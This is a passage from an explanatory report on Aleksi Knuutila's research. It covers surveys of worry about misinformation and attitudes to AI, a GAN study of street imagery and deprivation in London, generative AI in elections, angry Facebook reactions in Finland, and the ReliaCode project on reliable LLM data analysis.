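The researchers found no detectable relationship between people's worry about misinformation and experts' ratings of political disinformation in their country. The ratings came from the Digital Society Project, in which media scholars assess their own country on questions such as how often the government spreads false information on social media. The ratings cover governments and political parties, at home and abroad, but leave out much of what Knuutila had studied on YouTube and Telegram. The researchers did not count false posts or measure what people saw, so worry may still be related to the misinformation people actually encounter.

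### Too little worry or too much?

Knuutila and colleagues were concerned about countries where misinformation is common but people worry little about it. They recommended awareness campaigns there because people who see no threat have less reason to check what they read. They also urged governments to reduce the supply of misinformation rather than rely on individual vigilance alone.

Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, cite the World Risk Poll as a sign of growing alarm about misinformation, and argue that this alarm is greater than the evidence supports. In the studies they review, misinformation made up 0.15% of Americans' media diet and 0.16% of the time French people spent online. Over 30 days, 61% of the French participants visited no unreliable source. People who read false stories mostly agree with them already, and those who come to believe something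 new often do not act on it.

This criticism also applies to Knuutila's platform research, including the finding that removed Covid videos were shared almost 20 million times. As Altay and colleagues point out, people also share things to mock them or to express anger, so sharing something does not show that a person believes it. Very large numbers are also normal on the internet.

Altay and colleagues make a strong case against treating reach as influence, but it has limits. Their figures on people's media diets come from two rich countries and are weak evidence about Malawi or India. Averages also obscure the small minority who consume most of the misinformation, and even a small share of reading time can include a false medical claim that somebody acts on. Altay and colleagues accept that small numbers could matter to society.

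The poll recorded whether people worried, but not how much, about what, or how often they had seen false information. It therefore cannot show whether a low figure means that people are complacent or that they rarely come across false information. A government would need to know which before paying for an awareness campaign, since a campaign could also make people distrust accurate news.

### Attitudes to AI in 2025 and 2026

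Both studies are now dated. In 2019 most people had never knowingly used a chatbot, and the poll's wording suggested robots. Later surveys cover products that many respondents use.

Other surveys suggest that "help or harm" was too simple a choice. In Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, which covers 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% felt more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, at about half of adults. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal, and that the same people often feel both.

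Ipsos found that attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. The earlier Ipsos results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2025, 52% of respondents said AI products made them nervous, up from 39% in 2022, but 59% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, up from 52%. The list of countries changed over the years, so small changes in the percentages mean little.

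The contrast between a hopeful East Asia and a worried North America has lasted, with China still among the countries most excited about AI and the United States among the more nervous. The picture in Africa is less clear. The 2021 World Risk Poll found fear of AI in Eastern Africa, but Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) report in *Ipsos Global Survey* that three quarters of respondents in the Middle East and Africa trust AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe.

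Some of the difference may come from the questions, because trusting AI is not the same as expecting it to help one's country. The samples may also matter. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. Gallup's home visits also reached people who were offline, and those people were less hopeful, so the older poll may represent whole populations better, even though its answers are out of date.

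The newer surveys also come closer to the question that OxCAIGG wanted to answer. In the Ipsos data for 2025, an average of 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that more people trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. People who trust a government to regulate AI may not accept its use of AI in a welfare office, but these answers are much better evidence of attitudes towards governments than answers to a question about thinking robots.

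Some surveys now connect the two fears that Knuutila studied separately. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's effect on online disinformation, more so than people in most of the other countries surveyed.

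## What has he done and said about generative AI since Oxford?

Since Oxford, Knuutila has used a generative model to study what inequality looks like from the street, and he has commented publicly on AI in elections. He now leads ReliaCode, a project on how organisations could rely on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) to analyse data.

His first known post after Oxford was at the University of Jyväskylä, the affiliation he gave in a conference paper on emojis in Finnish politics, *I 🌹🍀🇫🇮 You!* (Kannasto, Laaksonen and Knuutila, 2023). In 2024 the University of Helsinki described him as one of its sociologists, without naming a department. He leads ReliaCode as a university researcher at the Helsinki Institute for Social Sciences and Humanities (HSSH). The university announced that he would start there in February but did not give the year.

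### Pictures of inequality in London

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. One makes images, the other tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. People mostly use GANs to edit features they can already name, such as the age of a face. In *Generative models for visualising abstract social processes* (2023), Knuutila started from official statistics on deprivation instead, and used a GAN called StyleGAN2 to find out which features of a street go with them. He worked in six steps:

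1. In July 2018 he downloaded 538,148 Google Street View images from within 15 kilometres of Trafalgar Square. Each showed the view to the left of the car.
2. He needed fairly uniform pictures, so he excluded high-rises, open fields, scaffolding and views at an angle. He sorted 1,000 images by hand, trained a simple classifier to sort the rest, and checked its choices himself. This left 14,564 images, on which he trained the GAN.
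3. He matched each image with its area's rank in the 2019 Indices of Multiple Deprivation. The areas are small, with about 1,700 residents each in London. He used the rankings for income, education and health. (The paper's abstract lists environmental quality instead of education, but the analysis does not include it.)
4. He located every photograph in the model's latent space. StyleGAN2 makes each image from a list of numbers, which works like a set of coordinates, and nearby coordinates produce similar images. Finding the coordinates that best reproduce an existing photograph is called inversion.
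5. For each ranking he took the photographs from the top and bottom fifths and fitted a support-vector machine, an algorithm that finds a flat boundary between two groups. The direction at right angles to this boundary leads from deprived to privileged streets.
6. He picked random points in the latent space and moved them along these directions, so that the model produced the same imaginary house in a gradually richer or healthier area.

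The directions overlap, because areas with well-educated residents also tend to be healthier. Knuutila removed the overlap with a formula for two directions n₁ and n₂, each of length 1:

n₁° = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

The term in brackets measures how much n₁ points in the same direction as n₂. In two dimensions, if n₁ is (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ is (1, 0), the overlap is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (1, 0) from n₁ leaves (0, 0.6), which is at right angles to n₂. This separates the directions geometrically, but it doesn't guarantee that a viewer will see only education change in one set of pictures and only health in another.

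To test whether the coordinates contained information about deprivation, Knuutila used them to predict which of the two groups a photograph came from. With the inversion method he chose, the F1 scores were 0.756 for income, 0.775 for education and 0.820 for health. Guessing would give about 0.5. Leaving out the middle three fifths of areas made the task easier. He does not mention making sure that photographs of the same street did not appear in both the training and the test data, so the model may have recognised some streets.

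In the generated images, areas with less education had more housing from the 1930s and the postwar years, while areas with more education had Victorian facades, decorated window frames and front gardens hidden by hedges. As income rose, white stucco replaced bare brick, and paving stones replaced tarmac pavements. Healthier areas had larger front gardens, more loft conversions and houses set further from the traffic. They also had more trees, but Knuutila writes that health had less to do with greenery than with the use of space. He put the model on a website, "This Inequality Does Not Exist", where visitors could change the images with sliders.

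Some of these results will not surprise anyone who knows London. Knuutila acknowledges that they are difficult to validate. Street View often misses the entrances to housing estates, and he had removed the high-rises, so the model mostly learned terraced houses. It therefore depicts low income as a poor terraced street and cannot depict it as a tower block. Inversion also loses details of the original photographs, and different inversion methods give different results.

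There is also no correct picture of "low income" to compare the images with. The F1 scores show that the photographs contain clues about deprivation, but the features a viewer notices in the generated images may not be those clues. Counting the hedges and stucco fronts in the original photographs from richer and poorer areas would be one way to check. The paper does not include such a count, so its findings are best treated as hypotheses about London's streets. Even a count that supported them would show only that these features correlate with deprivation, not why.

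### Fakes and elections

Knuutila's main public comments on generative AI are in *AI and elections*, which the University of Helsinki published for the 2024 election year. One of his examples was a fake recording that circulated in Slovakia days before a close vote in 2023. He expected last-minute attacks like this to become more common. He said nobody could tell how much the recording had affected the result, but that it had exposed the weakness of the platforms' rules and detection tools.

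Other uses were less deceptive. In Argentina's 2023 election, politicians and ordinary citizens made many AI memes, creating what the university called a free-for-all atmosphere. Campaigns elsewhere used AI to speak for imprisoned leaders or to reach voters in more languages.

Knuutila also warned against concentrating on realistic fakes. A cheapfake, made by slowing down a video or reordering someone's sentences, can mislead people without any AI. This weakens the worry that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, which also appears in the university's article. If crude editing already works, the cost of production was probably not what limited misinformation before.

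*Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 paper by Simon and Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, takes this argument much further. They argue that people overestimated AI's influence on the elections of 2023 and 2024, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more. Altay had earlier co-written the criticism of alarm about misinformation discussed above.

Their main reason is that persuading large numbers of voters is very hard, whatever the tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Fakes also have to compete for attention with everything else online, and voters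 judge what they see by party loyalties that many of them formed early in life.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute reached a similar conclusion using a different method. According to Government Technology, they examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19. They found no clear sign that results differed from what the polls suggested. But polls are often wrong by a few points, so this comparison would miss small effects, which can decide a close election like Slovakia's.

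I would put more weight on the experiments, except that they tested ordinary advertisements.

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones campaigns had in 2024. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that fakes swung those elections, but it is a weaker basis for predicting the next ones. Simon and Altay also limit their argument to broadly democratic countries.

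### When real recordings look fake

According to the university's article, the most certain effect is that people will start to distrust authentic media. Politicians can exploit this by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. The article's example is Carlos Melconian, an Argentine politician who stayed out of trouble after embarrassing recordings of him emerged in 2023.

During the 2024 American campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd meeting Kamala Harris were fake. The supposed proof was that the crowd did not appear in the reflection on her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd, that thousands of people had been there and that journalists had taken their own pictures. A politician can deny a private recording much more easily because there are no such witnesses.

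These cases show that the tactic exists, but not how often it works. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This makes Knuutila's concern more plausible, although AI may not be the cause of the excess scepticism. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* combines the two positions, arguing that generative AI had changed the information landscape less than people expected but could still help someone pass off authentic information as fake.

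### Angry posts and the Finns Party

Knuutila was also concerned about the algorithms that decide which posts people see. He argued that ranking posts by emotional reactions unintentionally promotes angry ones and encourages politicians to campaign angrily. The university linked this to the rise of the nationalist Finns Party in Finland's 2019 election.

The original study is a chapter in the Finnish national election study, *Viraali vihaisuus ja tahmea nauru* (Knuutila and Laaksonen, 2020), whose title means "Viral anger and sticky laughter". Knuutila and Salla-Maaria Laaksonen collected 78,835 Facebook posts by candidates and party organisations from the six months before the vote. They then compared the number of times people shared or commented on each post with the reactions it received. These are the correlations, calculated on the logarithms of the counts so that a few hugely popular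 posts would not dominate:

| Reaction | Correlation with shares | Correlation with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| Angry | 0.503 | 0.489 |
| Love | 0.481 | 0.563 |
| Wow | 0.473 | 0.545 |
| Haha | 0.468 | 0.576 |
| Sad | 0.442 | 0.432 |

Of the five emotional reactions, anger had the strongest link with shares by a small margin, but the ordinary like had a stronger one. Popular posts get more shares and more reactions of every kind, so these numbers are weak evidence about anger in particular.

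In a better test, Knuutila and Laaksonen found that people shared a post more when anger made up a larger part of its reactions. They acknowledge that this relationship was not strong, but they found no similarly clear pattern for any other emotion. They describe Finnish political communication as fairly positive overall, since love was the dominant reaction to most posts.

The Finns Party and its candidates published 66 of the 100 posts that drew the most angry reactions, and the Left Alliance published 28. Criticism of immigration was the most common theme (45 posts), followed by criticism of the government (29). The sample probably understates the Finns Party's share, because its leader, Jussi Halla-aho, used a personal profile that the researchers could not include.

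The list of political pages came from Vaalivahti ("Election Watch"), a project Knuutila had run at Open Knowledge Finland. In its final report, *Kohdennetut viestit eduskuntavaaleissa 2019* (Knuutila, 2020), he noted that the Finns Party's pages had no more followers than other parties' pages but got clearly more shares and comments. About 1,250 volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The roughly 9,500 recorded advertisements showed no clear abuses of targeting, and most volunteers saw advertisements from across the political spectrum. But Facebook had blocked such tools from collecting the targeting criteria, which made abuses harder to find.

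Facebook had announced that its algorithm gave extra weight to emotional reactions, whichever emotion they expressed. Knuutila and Laaksonen found that anger made up a larger share of the reactions to posts that drew unusually many reactions compared with their page's average. An algorithm that promotes such posts would therefore promote anger as a side effect.

This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers had no data on how many people Facebook showed each post to. They say in the analysis that public information cannot settle the question, but write in the conclusion that they found evidence that the algorithm made angry posts more visible. The first statement is safer. The study also has no data on votes, so it cannot show that angry reactions helped the Finns Party in the election.

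Later research supports the link between anger and sharing. *‘More than a feeling’*, a study of Facebook in the Norwegian, Swedish and Danish elections of 2021 and 2022, found that angry reactions were associated with more sharing and love reactions with less, and that populist parties benefited most. *Populist MPs on Facebook*, which covers 10,355 posts by members of parliament in Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden, found that populists' posts attracted more emotional reactions, especially anger.

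The comments on politicians' pages look friendlier. For the 2023 emoji paper, Kannasto and colleagues studied 15,462 comments posted on the pages of 18 leading Finnish politicians in the last month of the 2019 campaign. The most common emojis were the thumbs up and the Finnish flag, and people mostly used emojis to express support. But party leaders' pages attract their supporters, and the sample again left out Halla-aho.

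The university's article also described the alternative of ranking posts by whether they engage different kinds of users. Suppose one post gets 1,000 reactions, nearly all from a single party's supporters, and another gets 400, split evenly among supporters of four parties. Ranking by total reactions puts the first post on top, while a "bridging" algorithm could favour the second.

A bridging algorithm would need a way to tell the groups apart, and it could demote complaints that matter a lot to one group and little to others. Knuutila and Laaksonen note, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that anger can help people recognise injustice. Some of the angriest posts in their sample were the Left Alliance's attacks on cuts to social security. The algorithm might have demoted these along with the posts about immigrants.

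### ReliaCode

Knuutila's current project, ReliaCode, concerns the use of LLMs for data analysis. LLMs have changed software development a great deal, but organisations have been slower to use them for data analysis, according to the University of Helsinki's *Aleksi Knuutila is joining HSSH leading the ReliaCode project*. Analysts can tolerate few errors, and other people must be able to repeat and check their work. An LLM usually chooses each piece of its output partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers.

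The Finnish Research Council and the public innovation agency Business Finland fund ReliaCode. The researchers plan to combine LLMs with deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. They also plan to develop ways of checking that LLM-written code does what the user intended and obeys any relevant constraints.

An invented example shows why they would need both. A city wants to know how long families wait for a day-care place. Its records show that three families got a place after 10, 20 and 30 days, and two are still waiting after 60 and 90 days. An LLM that works out the answer in its own text may give different numbers on different days. If it instead writes a short program for ordinary database software to run, the saved program will give the same answer every time, and an auditor can read each step.

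But a program that averages only the completed cases gives 20 days, while one that includes everybody gives 42. Even 42 is too low, since two families are still waiting. Both programs run without errors and give repeatable results, so determinism cannot show which one the city needs. A check on intent could show the user, in plain language, that the program had left out two families. A constraint could require the program to account for every application.

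Checking intent looks harder. People often have not decided such details when they ask a question, so there may be no complete intention to compare the code with. Asking them about every assumption would be safer but would use up much of the time the LLM was supposed to save.

The team will work with pilot organisations, which the university has not named, and look for ways to turn the work into a commercial product. The announcement contains plans but no results. The pilots could test whether employees notice a wrong assumption when the system points it out, which cannot be tested by running the code alone.
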